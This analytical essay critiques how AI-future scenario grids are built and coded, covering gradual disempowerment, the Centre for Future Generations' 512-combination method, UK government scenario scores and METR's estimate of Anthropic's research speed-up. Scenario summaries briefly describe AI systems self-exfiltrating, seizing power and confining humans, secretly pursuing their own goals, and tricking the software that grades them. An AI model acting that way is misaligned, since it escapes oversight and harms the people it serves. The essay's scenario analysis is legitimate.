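A column on who governs may name the wrong party, because office-holders can sign decisions that someone else has effectively made. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could happen on a large scale without any AI seizing power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because people control them explicitly, through means such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. Labour receives about 60 per cent of US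 national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent, so businesses need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they rely on most citizens obeying the law voluntarily.

If AI systems took over most of this work, elections could continue while governments had less reason to care about the results. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits and so has little incentive to represent its citizens. They also expect the pressures to reinforce one another. Companies that gain from replacing workers could use their new wealth to influence policy and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier.

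This suggests splitting the first column into one for who holds office and one for whose wishes determine what happens. A coder can test the second by asking whether the outcome would change if people wanted something different.

| Future | Who holds office? | Whose wishes settle what happens? |
|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent Dictator** | One AI | The AI's |
| **Protector God** | Humans | The AI's, wherever it chooses to intervene |
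| **Enslaved God** | Not stated | Those of the humans who confine the AI |
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Humans | Decreasingly humans', and perhaps no single ruler's |

Protector God and gradual disempowerment have similar entries in the column for office, and in both, people may overestimate their influence. But Protector God has a hidden ruler, whereas the process Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no coordinated attempt to gain power. Many firms and governments each delegate a little more to AI because their competitors do. "Who governs?" then has no good answer, and whether power is visible is hard to code because there may be no ruler to see. Lukes spoke of power only where someone could have acted differently, so a coder who followed him might enter "not applicable" where an investigator looking for a culprit would enter "no".

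The distinction also raises doubts about the most popular row in the grid. In Egalitarian Utopia, robots make the goods and nobody has to work, so the government doesn't need its citizens' labour. Their influence over it depends on explicit control, which the descriptions leave out. But one of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe involves companies that grow rich from AI and buy influence, and a society without private property would have no such companies. Their argument leaves open whether the guaranteed income is secure, but it doesn't show that the guarantee would fail.

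Under gradual disempowerment, people may or may not have their material needs met. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, perhaps through a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because markets stop supplying what they need. The flowchart for gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* leads only to absolute disempowerment, with people out of work and unable to afford what they need to survive. That is a legitimate version of the scenario, but a grid that entered "no" under provision based on this flowchart would omit the version in which people are comfortable but have little power.

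It is uncertain how likely any of this is. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the effect of needing people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a world where people keep the right to vote and their representatives approve what algorithms recommend. In his simulation, human institutions pass the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. He wrote the simulation's equations to represent his argument, so these figures are not evidence of how fast a real government would change. The useful part of this literature for a grid is the distinction between holding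 office and having influence, which applies however likely these scenarios are.

### What an incomplete row allows a reader to conclude

A row with *k* unresolved yes-or-no cells has up to 2ᵏ completions (ways of filling in all those cells). The Enslaved God row has three such cells, so it stands for up to 2³ = 8 futures.

The true number can be smaller because some completions contradict themselves. Gatekeeper has four unresolved cells, each with two possible answers, so it has up to 16 completions. The first cell can be "humans" or "one AI". If it is "one AI", people cannot escape the AI's rule because its ban applies everywhere, so the second cell has only one possible answer. The first two cells therefore have three possible combinations instead of four, and the row has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 completions.

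"Not applicable" cells don't add to the count because they have no missing answer. The other 11 unresolved cells allow up to 2¹¹ = 2,048 different grids, or 1,536 after the Gatekeeper correction. Only disputed cells need a consistency rule. Anyone who decides that a permanent ban amounts to government must apply that decision to every row, whereas a new detail about borders in Egalitarian Utopia would affect only that future.

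A comparison between two futures is safe only if it holds under every completion of both. Zookeeper's row is complete, with "no" for exit and "yes" for provision and visible power, so it can serve as the fixed side of an example. Take two claims about Enslaved God, treating "yes" as better than "no" on each question:

- **Claim A:** people in Enslaved God are at least as free to leave as people in Zookeeper.
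- **Claim B:** people in Enslaved God do at least as well as people in Zookeeper on exit, provision and visible power.

| Can people leave? | Do they get what they need? | Can they see who rules? | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| Yes | Yes | No | Holds | Fails |
| Yes | No | Yes | Holds | Fails |
| Yes | No | No | Holds | Fails |
| No | Yes | Yes | Holds | Holds |
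| No | Yes | No | Holds | Fails |
| No | No | Yes | Holds | Fails |
| No | No | No | Holds | Fails |

Claim A holds because Zookeeper already has the lowest possible answer on exit. The stronger claim "freer to leave" would fail in the last four lines. Claim B fails in six of the eight completions. In the last line, some humans control the AI, but everyone else is trapped, hungry and unable to see who is responsible. A reader who prefers Enslaved God because humans govern in it has assumed one of the better lines without saying so.

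The six failures do not mean that Claim B has a 75 per cent chance of being false, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the completions. The cells are also probably not independent. Controllers who want to share the wealth may be more willing to let people leave, so the first and last lines could be more likely than the mixed ones.

Adding conditions can repair an unsafe comparison. For example, "If its controllers provide for everyone and act openly, people in Enslaved God do at least as well as people in Zookeeper on these three questions" is true in both completions that meet the conditions. Comparing two incomplete rows, such as Enslaved God and Gatekeeper, takes more work because there are up to 8 × 12 = 96 pairs of completions to check. A reader can instead compare the worst completion of the future that is supposed to do better with the best completion of the other. If the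 claim holds for that pair on every question it mentions, it holds for all the other pairs.

### Two futures with the same "yes"

Resolved cells can also mislead by giving the same answer for different situations. Egalitarian Utopia and Zookeeper both correctly have "yes" under material provision. But people in Egalitarian Utopia have a guaranteed income, while the keeper in Zookeeper feeds its humans by choice and could stop. Those humans are in the same position as Pettit's slave with the kind master.

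Broad categories have the same effect outside tables. Innovation Vista's summary of the book sorts the futures by whether superintelligence coexists with humans, somebody prevents it, or humanity goes extinct. It puts Zookeeper and Libertarian Utopia under peaceful coexistence, which it describes as a friendly AI wanting to live with humans. Classifying Zookeeper this way is defensible because the AI doesn't kill its humans, but someone who saw only the category would not guess that it keeps them in cages.

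One possible repair is to split the column in two:

| Future | Do people get what they need? | Can the supplier stop at will? |
|---|---|---|
| **Egalitarian Utopia** | Yes | No |
| **Zookeeper** | Yes | Yes |
| **Benevolent Dictator** | Yes | Yes |

The new column separates the income from the zoo food, as intended. Its "no" depends on reading "guaranteed" as a promise that binds whoever governs, and the descriptions do not identify who could repeal it. The column also groups Zookeeper with Benevolent Dictator, although the first AI supplies the bare necessities and the second a life of luxury. A third column, on whether people get more than the necessities, would separate those two.

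Each column adds eight cells to the full grid, and most have no answer. Only the three futures in the small table above have a known supplier, so the cells for the other five are unresolved under both "Can the supplier stop at will?" and the column about necessities.

| Version of the grid | Cells | Unresolved cells | Completions of the whole grid, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four columns | 32 | 15 | 2,048 |
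| With a column on stopping at will | 40 | 20 | 32,768 |
| With a further column on more than necessities | 48 | 25 | 524,288 |

The growth to 524,288 completions shows that adding questions to describe a few rows more precisely makes the rest of the grid less definite. A question is worth adding when its answer could change a conclusion that a reader wants to draw. Whether the supplier can stop at will clearly matters to a reader choosing between Egalitarian Utopia and Zookeeper, but not to one who only wants to know in which futures people starve.

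A simpler repair is to keep one column and give it more exact values, such as "yes, by entitlement", "yes, at the supplier's will" and "no". This adds no cells to the grid. In a morphological analysis, it produces as many combinations as adding a column. Four yes-or-no descriptors give 16 combinations, and giving provision three values raises that to 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. A fifth yes-or-no descriptor would give 32, but in half of these people get nothing, so whether the supplier can stop has no meaning. Those 16 combinations collapse into 8, which again leaves 24. The choice is therefore about presentation. Exact values suit a small grid, while a separate column makes it easier to find every future in which someone could cut off the supply.

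### Measuring whether two coders agree

One person made all 32 entries in the main grid. A second coder, working independently from the same descriptions and definitions, might fill it in differently. The simplest measure of their agreement is the share of cells on which they match. But two coders who guessed would also match sometimes, and they would do so often if both used one code for most cells. In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

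κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of matches, and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance if each coder assigned codes to cells at random, using each code as often as before. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose that two coders go through a grid of 32 cells and mark each one as resolved or unresolved. These are invented results:

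| | Coder B: resolved | Coder B: unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: resolved** | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| **Coder A: unresolved** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | 20 | 12 | 32 |

The two coders agree on 16 + 8 = 24 cells, so *pₒ* = 24/32 = 0.75. Each coder marks 20 of 32 cells, or 0.625, as resolved. By chance, both would choose "resolved" on 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.39 of the cells and "unresolved" on 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.14, so *pₑ* is about 0.53. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.47. This is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's (1977) widely used scale, though they acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary.

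The same 75 per cent agreement can be much less impressive. If both coders mark 24 cells as resolved and disagree on the other eight, four in each direction, they never agree on an unresolved cell. Each has marked 28 of 32 cells as resolved, so chance alone would produce about 78 per cent agreement, and kappa is about −0.14. The coders show no shared ability to recognise a gap, which the four codes require.

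With so few cells, kappa is also imprecise. The usual approximation gives the first example a 95 per cent interval from about 0.15 to 0.79, which ranges from slight to substantial agreement on the same scale. The approximation also assumes that the cells are independent, and in the main grid they are not. Anyone who notices that Conquerors leaves no people alive will enter "not applicable" in all four cells of that row, so one observation produces four easy matches. Reporting kappa with and without that row would show how much of the agreement depends on it.

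High agreement doesn't show that the entries are correct. Two coders who have seen the same film about a benevolent robot might fill the same gap with the same guess. Basic kappa also treats all mismatches alike, although "not stated" against "left open" is a smaller disagreement than "yes" against "no". In 1968, Cohen published a weighted version that lets analysts count some mismatches as more serious than others, but they have to justify the weights.

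The location of the mismatches is usually more useful than their total. If they cluster in one column, its wording is probably at fault. For example, some coders might take "exit" to mean moving between the dictator's sectors. If they cluster in one row, the scenario's description probably lacks detail. Two coders who disagree about who governs in Gatekeeper first have to decide whether one permanent ban is enough to make the AI a government. Rereading the chapter won't settle this, because they already agree on what the AI does.

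## From 512 combinations to five scenarios: the Centre for Future Generations

Unlike Tegmark, who wrote his stories first, a team at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, chose descriptors and combined their values by morphological analysis before writing any narratives. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five resulting stories, each with two endings.

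| Scenario | What happens | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Plateau** | AI progress stalls and smaller models spread | *A Bright Winter*: AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool | *Decentralised Mayhem*: hackers use a downloadable model whose safeguards have failed |
| **Big AI** | Three American companies dominate | *The Agent Economy*: AI does 40 per cent of US cognitive work | *Silicon Blackmail*: the companies threaten to withdraw their services, and governments back down |
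| **Diplomacy** | An AI system copies itself out of its developer's control, and governments start to cooperate | *Licensed Utopia*: a treaty licenses a few developers | *Unstable Pause*: a US–China agreement starts to give way |
| **Arms Race** | The US and China run secret state-backed projects | *Hot War*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar World*: a blockade of Taiwan ends in an uneasy truce |
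| **Take-off** | AI systems take over AI research | *The Cognitive Revolution*: people live in abundance and AI runs most things | *Loss of Control*: AI systems seize power and keep the surviving humans in safe zones |

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre counts 25 parameters in its first list, although the lists it published name 22. Each had to be able to change a major policy or investment decision. Twenty-five yes-or-no parameters would give more than 33 million combinations, so the team kept only the parameters it considered reasonably independent of one another. It set aside "upstream" parameters, such as a global recession, because they matter mainly through their effect on others, and "downstream" ones, such as job loss, because they mostly follow from others. The remaining nine give 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

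| Descriptor | What "yes" means |
|---|---|
| **Useful agents** | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| **Automated AI research** | AI agents could speed up all of AI research and development (R&D) at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it |
| **Guardrails** | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools are good enough to prevent large-scale misuse |
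| **Scalable alignment** | Someone knows a method that makes AI systems share their developers' goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work |
| **Narrow US lead** | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| **Clear front-runner** | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
| **Powerful open-weight models** | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training size |
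| **US–China rivalry** | Both governments run huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI |
| **Safety agreement** | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, are bound by limits on AI development |

None of these descriptors covers exit options, material provision or visible power, though the stories include such details. In Loss of Control, for example, the people in the safe zones live in comfort and are free as long as they never try to leave, much like the humans in Tegmark's Zookeeper. But these details were added when the stories were written, so the 512 combinations can't show which other futures share them.

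### What the four exclusions remove

The team next looked at pairs and triplets of values and discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It published four exclusions but did not say how many combinations each one removes, so the counts below are this report's own.

| Excluded combination | The Centre's reason | Removed if applied alone | Left after this line |
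|---|---|---|---|
| No automated research, no scalable alignment | Alignment matters less if AI is less capable | 128 | 384 |
| No automated research, US–China rivalry | Governments would probably not race without rapid gains | 128 | 320 |
| Open-weight models, inadequate guardrails | The team wanted open-weight models only in futures with misuse | 128 | 240 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, no agreement | The two kinds of lead cannot coexist without an agreement | 64 | 210 |

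Each excluded pair fixes two of the nine answers and leaves seven free, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The excluded triplet removes 2⁶ = 64. The two pairs that involve automated research have 64 combinations in common, so together they remove 128 + 128 − 64 = 192 of the 512 combinations and leave 320. The remaining pair and the triplet share no descriptor with any other exclusion in the table, so the pair keeps three quarters of what is left (320 × ¾ = 240) and the triplet keeps seven eighths of that (240 × ⅞ = 210).

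The front-runner exclusion comes closest to a contradiction. If an American company is at least a year ahead of everyone, its lead over China cannot be under a year. The condition about an agreement makes sense too, because the Centre allows the front-runner to be a multilateral consortium, which could be far ahead of American and Chinese companies that are close to each other. A Chinese front-runner is harder to classify, since an American developer that trails is literally "less than 1 year ahead".

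The team ruled out an arms race without automated research as implausible, but the Centre's own Arms Race story casts doubt on that judgement. In the story, the American and Chinese governments launch their projects in the second half of 2026 because they expect AI to become decisive, but research accelerates dramatically only in late 2027. For about a year, the story seems to fit a combination that the team excluded. The descriptors have no dates, so they cannot show whether the arms race or automated research came first.

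The team made the other two exclusions because it found the futures they remove less useful. The Centre calls open-weight models without large-scale misuse plausible, but says it left them out because misuse matters more for policy and because it wanted fewer scenarios. Usefulness is not one of Ritchey's three grounds for striking out a pair, unless it counts as a normative constraint. The choice suits a government preparing for misuse, but a government considering a ban on open-weight models also needs to know what it would lose by banning them if misuse stayed rare. In the surviving combinations, it would find powerful open-weight models only alongside misuse, because the team removed the other combinations.

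After the alignment exclusion, every remaining combination without automated research has "yes" for scalable alignment, as if someone had solved the problem. But the Plateau mentions no solution, and its companies struggle with AI systems that trick the software grading them. "Not applicable" would have been a better entry, because it would have merged the two answers without choosing one and still left 320 combinations.

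None of the published exclusions involves useful agents, so 84 of the 210 combinations have AI that could triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably do a six-step office task. This pairing is conceivable if AI becomes very good at programming and little else, but it seems at least as strange as an arms race without automated research. Excluding it would leave 126 combinations.

### Two apparent slips

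The Centre for Future Generations defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, but when it explains the front-runner exclusion, it describes the same parameter as the US being ahead "for at least 1 year". The second wording is probably a mistake, since the word "narrow" and the team's example of an arms race both fit a lead of less than a year.

The difference matters because an American front-runner must be at least a year ahead of China. If the later description is correct, the exclusion removes every future in which one American company is far ahead of everyone and no safety agreement exists. Such a future is neither contradictory nor far-fetched. None of the ten endings describes it, but the grouping stage, rather than the exclusion, may be the reason.

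The code for open-weight models contradicts the team's explanation. The team says it excluded futures with powerful open-weight models but *without* large-scale misuse. The printed code has 1 for open-weight models and 0 for guardrails, and 0 means the guardrails are not good enough to prevent misuse. Taken literally, this removes the futures the team wanted to keep, including Decentralised Mayhem. In that ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards of an open-weight model in December 2027, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Since the Centre published this ending, the team presumably applied the intended rule and printed the wrong digit.

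Changing the 0 to a 1 would not fully fix the exclusion, because the guardrails descriptor covers *closed* models and biological design tools. Good safeguards on those do not prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download and alter. The team needed a descriptor for whether large-scale misuse happens. Even with one, Decentralised Mayhem would be hard to code, because the Centre's threshold for economic damage is 100 billion dollars and the story mentions only "billions".

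Neither slip affects the total, so checking only the count would not reveal them. A yes-or-no exclusion always removes the same number of combinations when one of its values is reversed, so 210 survive whichever version the team used. However, correcting the open-weight code replaces 70 of the 210 surviving futures, and switching to the other meaning of the US lead replaces 30.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

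The published exclusions leave 41 per cent of the combinations, well above Ritchey's usual 1 to 10 per cent. Most of the narrowing therefore came later, when the team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups by similarity. If changing one answer would not alter the main story or its policy implications, the team merged that variant into another scenario. No rule determined these decisions, and the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that some nuanced variations were lost. There is no record of the individual judgements, so a critic who thinks two futures belonged in separate groups cannot point to the one they dispute.

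The stories also kept changing after the grouping. About 20 experts from academia, civil society and government commented on drafts, mostly in autumn 2024. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but it added Multipolar World after some experts suggested that the rival powers might hold back. It also added an ending to Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models. These changes probably made the set more useful, but because of them the final endings did not come from the 512 combinations alone.

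Neither the method page nor the collected stories give each ending's answers for the nine descriptors, and some endings would probably have the same answers. In both The Agent Economy and Silicon Blackmail, three American companies sell capable agents, China lags, and no treaty exists. The endings differ in whether the companies use their position to overrule governments, which no descriptor covers. Hot War and Multipolar World diverge on whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it. The team had considered a Taiwan parameter and classified it as upstream, but it would not have separated these endings either, because its definition covers both invasion and blockade.

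The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* introduces its scenarios using only two variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control advanced development. Özcan and colleagues say that these variables are not precisely defined and that the scenarios' placements are approximate. The Centre also chose not to give likelihoods for the scenarios.

### A threefold speed-up, yes or no

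A yes-or-no descriptor cannot show partial change. Under automated AI research, "no" covers both a world where AI contributes nothing to research and one where it makes research 2.9 times as fast. The stories include gains within that range. In Big AI, agents make research progress 50 per cent faster than it was in 2024. In Take-off, AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms by mid-2026, but a shortage of computing power limits the overall gain to 1.5 times, and the tripling comes in 2027.

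Reports from late 2026 put a real developer, the AI company Anthropic, in this range. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* give the main figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own, more cautious statement from August.

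| Measure | Reported value | Answer with a threshold of three |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in benchmark scores, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | No |
| METR's overall estimate of the pace of progress | About twice, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Almost certainly no |
| Anthropic's public statement in August | "not yet by a factor of 2" | No |
| Employees' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times | Yes, if individual productivity counted |

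The 12-fold figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the messaging service Slack, and it measures people's own work rather than the whole research process. Researchers who write code much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. The 1.9 figure is better evidence, but it also doesn't quite match the Centre's question, because it measures how fast the models improve and METR attributes only about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If AI contributed 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.7. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

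The Centre's definition doesn't specify a baseline for the threefold speed-up. METR's baseline is the period before October 2025, when researchers were already using AI, so the speed-up relative to no AI at all could be larger. The Centre also asks what AI agents *could* do, even if nobody deploys them that way, whereas METR studied what Anthropic was doing.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

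The best answer for Anthropic in October 2026 is still "no", as it would have been throughout the preceding months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the document that came with one of Anthropic's models estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, and that a later document estimated about 1.7. A grid with a single threshold would not have recorded this change.

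Scalable alignment is hard to mark "yes" for late 2026, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. With "no" for both automated AI research and scalable alignment, the world then was in a combination that the team discarded. The team reasoned that alignment is less critical when AI research is not automated, though it did not call the combination impossible. That reasoning works poorly for a world partway to the threshold, because AI agents had already caused several serious hacking incidents that year.

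Adding a middle answer, for speed-ups from 1.5 to just under 3, would help. It would contain the whole 95 per cent interval for the benchmark scores, and the team could have limited the alignment exclusion to speed-ups below 1.5. The number of combinations would rise from 512 to 768, but the number of value pairs to check only from 144 to 160.

### Compute curves that follow from the stories

The Centre for Future Generations also published curves for each scenario, including one for the size of the largest AI training run completed each year. That curve starts from an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2024 and grows by an annual factor that the team chose to match the scenario's narrative. If the factor is a constant *g*, the largest run in 2028 would use 4.6 × 10²⁶ × *g*⁴ FLOP.

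| Scenario | Growth factor that the team chose | Largest run in 2028 at constant growth |
|---|---|---|
| **The Plateau** | 2.5 | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| **Big AI** | 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| **Diplomacy** and **Arms Race** | 3.25 | 5.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| **Take-off** | 3.5 | 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The published curves rise more slowly because the team also reduced growth over time, most sharply in the Plateau and least in Take-off. The team then adjusted some curves for events in the plot. For example, growth slows in Hot War after the invasion of Taiwan and speeds up in Loss of Control when AI systems try to consolidate power.

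The curves are therefore not independent evidence for the stories. Take-off is at the top because the team gave it the highest growth factor to match its story of rapid progress. Outside data at least informed the starting point, but the team chose the differences between scenarios. Yet the Centre says that comparing scenarios is more informative than any single number.

The outside sources are not fully independent of the stories either. The team took its yearly upper limits from AI 2027, another scenario project, and two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, commented on the Centre's drafts. Any resemblance between the Centre's fast scenarios and AI 2027 is partly due to these shared people and assumptions.

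The second set of curves, which shows scores on RE-Bench, has the same limitation. RE-Bench is a set of seven AI research tasks on which a score of 1 represents a strong reference solution. The team started from a score of 0.75 in 2024 and generally added 0.05 to 0.1 a year in gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in fast ones. The Centre calls these figures demonstrative rather than predictive.

Putting numbers on a story can still expose contradictions in it. In Take-off, Özcan and colleagues assume that training compute grows more than fivefold a year and that the leading models of 2028 exceed 10²⁹ FLOP. But the curve uses a growth factor of only 3.5, which gives 6.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP even without any slowdown. The story's figure may cover more stages of training than the curve does, but the growth rates still differ.

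### Graded ratings in a study of Earth's technosphere

The Centre either excluded a pair or kept it, whereas Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) graded their pairs in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*. They imagined Earth a thousand years from now to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. The technosphere is the physical part of human technology, from cities to satellites. Three descriptors for the economy, politics and society gave 16 combinations, and five for technology gave 360, making 16 × 360 = 5,760 possible futures.

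The researchers rated the consistency of each pair of values from 0 (none) to 3 (high). They asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft short arguments for and against each pair, then reviewed the drafts and made the decisions themselves. This saved considerable time, but some of Claude's assessments were wrong. Reviewers will catch such errors only if they aren't swayed by fluent arguments. To test this, a second group could rate the pairs without seeing the drafts.

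For the economy, politics and society, the researchers kept pairs rated 2 or 3, which eliminated 8 of 20 pairs and left three combinations. For technology, they kept only pairs rated 3, which eliminated 50 of 113 and left 11 combinations. Combining the two sets gave 3 × 11 = 33 futures. The researchers then judged, yes or no, whether the social and technological halves of each future fitted together culturally, which left 16. They merged similar futures to get ten scenarios.

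Grading pairs keeps information that simply excluding them would lose. A critic who finds the technology cut-off too strict can restore the pairs rated 2 and see which futures return. But the cut-off is still a choice, and it differed between the two halves, so pairs rated 2 were removed in the technology half but kept in the other. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention that a smaller set would be less work to analyse, which is a practical reason and not evidence that the discarded futures were inconsistent. Their last check used no grades and removed 17 of the 33 futures.

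They also recorded which value of each descriptor fits the Earth of 2024. That combination passed every filter and became part of a scenario called "Wild West", in which competition for scarce resources intensifies. Checking whether the present passes is a simple test of any set of exclusions, because the present is certainly possible. If a rule excludes it, either the rule or the definition of a value needs changing. The Centre could have run the same test on its nine descriptors before it wrote the stories.

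## Futures scored by level: the UK government and the OECD

The Centre for Future Generations answered each of its nine questions with yes or no. The UK's Government Office for Science, which advises the prime minister and cabinet on scientific evidence, also began with two-way splits but scored its finished scenarios from 1 to 5. A score can record partial change, such as AI use that is high but not universal. However, readers may add the scores up like exam marks to find the best future, and these scores cannot support that use.

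### Five uncertainties and an expert vote

The Government Office for Science made its first set of AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for that November's AI Safety Summit, and published it in April 2025. According to *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the team grouped 27 sub-uncertainties into five "critical uncertainties", factors that are both important to the future of AI and hard to predict. The five were capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context.

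The team described two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then tested every outcome against every other and dropped combinations it found implausible or incoherent. This left 13 combinations, or 41 per cent, the same share that remains after the Centre's published exclusions. Experts voted on the 13 to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. The method chapter doesn't list the 19 rejected combinations or the votes, so readers can't check which judgement ruled out a particular future.

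| Scenario (2023 set) | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Disappoints** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| **AI "Wild West"** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **AI Disrupts the Workforce** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **Unpredictable Advanced AI** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The scores restore detail that the two-way splits removed. AI "Wild West" scores 3 for both capability and use, so it falls between four of the original 32 combinations.

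The experts also recorded which outcomes they thought went together. For example, they associated high use of AI with controlled access, good safety and high global cooperation. The team treated these associations as tendencies, since Knife's Edge has the highest use score but only a 2 for cooperation.

No scenario in the set scores above 3 on cooperation. The Office left out largely benign futures because it wanted officials to test their policies against difficult conditions, so the lack of higher scores is not evidence that close cooperation is unlikely.

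### Six axes and thirty scores

The second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), appeared in June. It gives each of its six uncertainties a five-point axis and describes both ends.

| Axis | What 1 means | What 5 means |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
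| **Distribution and model access** | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI, and the public has limited access | Many compete, downloadable models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| **Security** | AI often evades human control, and severe malfunctions and misuse are widespread | AI does what its operators intend, and malfunctions and misuse are rarer and milder |
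| **Adoption** | People use AI regularly, but for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI is present throughout the economy and daily life and has significant autonomy |
| **Labour displacement** | AI mostly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI mostly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| **Global cooperation** | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict, and supply chains break down | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards for governing AI |

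The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the Office considers plausible by 2030. AI is still in wide use in a future that scores 1 on adoption, and some people still misuse it in one that scores 5 on security. The Office doesn't score the world of 2026, so readers can't tell from the scores alone how far each future is from the present.

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and the technology has less effect than people expected. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and criminals exploit them. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved and overall unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, AI of the same ability pushes unemployment to recession levels, and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, AI surpasses experts at almost everything,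 and the leading system secretly pursues goals of its own.

| Scenario (2026 set) | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

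The Office says it used the same method as in 2023, but it reports no new shortlist or vote. Splitting each of the six axes two ways would give 64 combinations, while five-point scores allow 15,625 (5⁶). Four of the five scenarios revise earlier ones, and the team added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

### What changed between the sets

Labour displacement used to be part of the uncertainty about use. The Office separated the two after comments from peer reviewers, because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. The scores support having separate columns, since Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but Augmented Growth scores 2 for displacement and Take-Off scores 5.

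The team also moved constraints, such as shortages of data and chips, from the access axis to the capability axis, where it thought they had a more direct effect. This makes old and new access scores hard to compare. AI Disappoints scored 1 for access. Open-source developers get a chance to catch up in this scenario, which suggests fairly wide access, but high-quality data is scarce, which counted towards a low score under the old definition. Its successor, Slow Burn, scored 3, and the scores do not show how much of the increase comes from wider access and how much from the new definition. The document is also inconsistent, as an annex lists the increase as 1 to 2.

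The ends of the capability axis moved too, because the Office defines them relative to the technology of the day. AI Disappoints and Slow Burn both score 1, but AI in Slow Burn is much more capable. It writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer, while AI in AI Disappoints struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close supervision. So although Open Frontier scores two points lower on capability than its predecessor, AI "Wild West", its AI isn't necessarily weaker.

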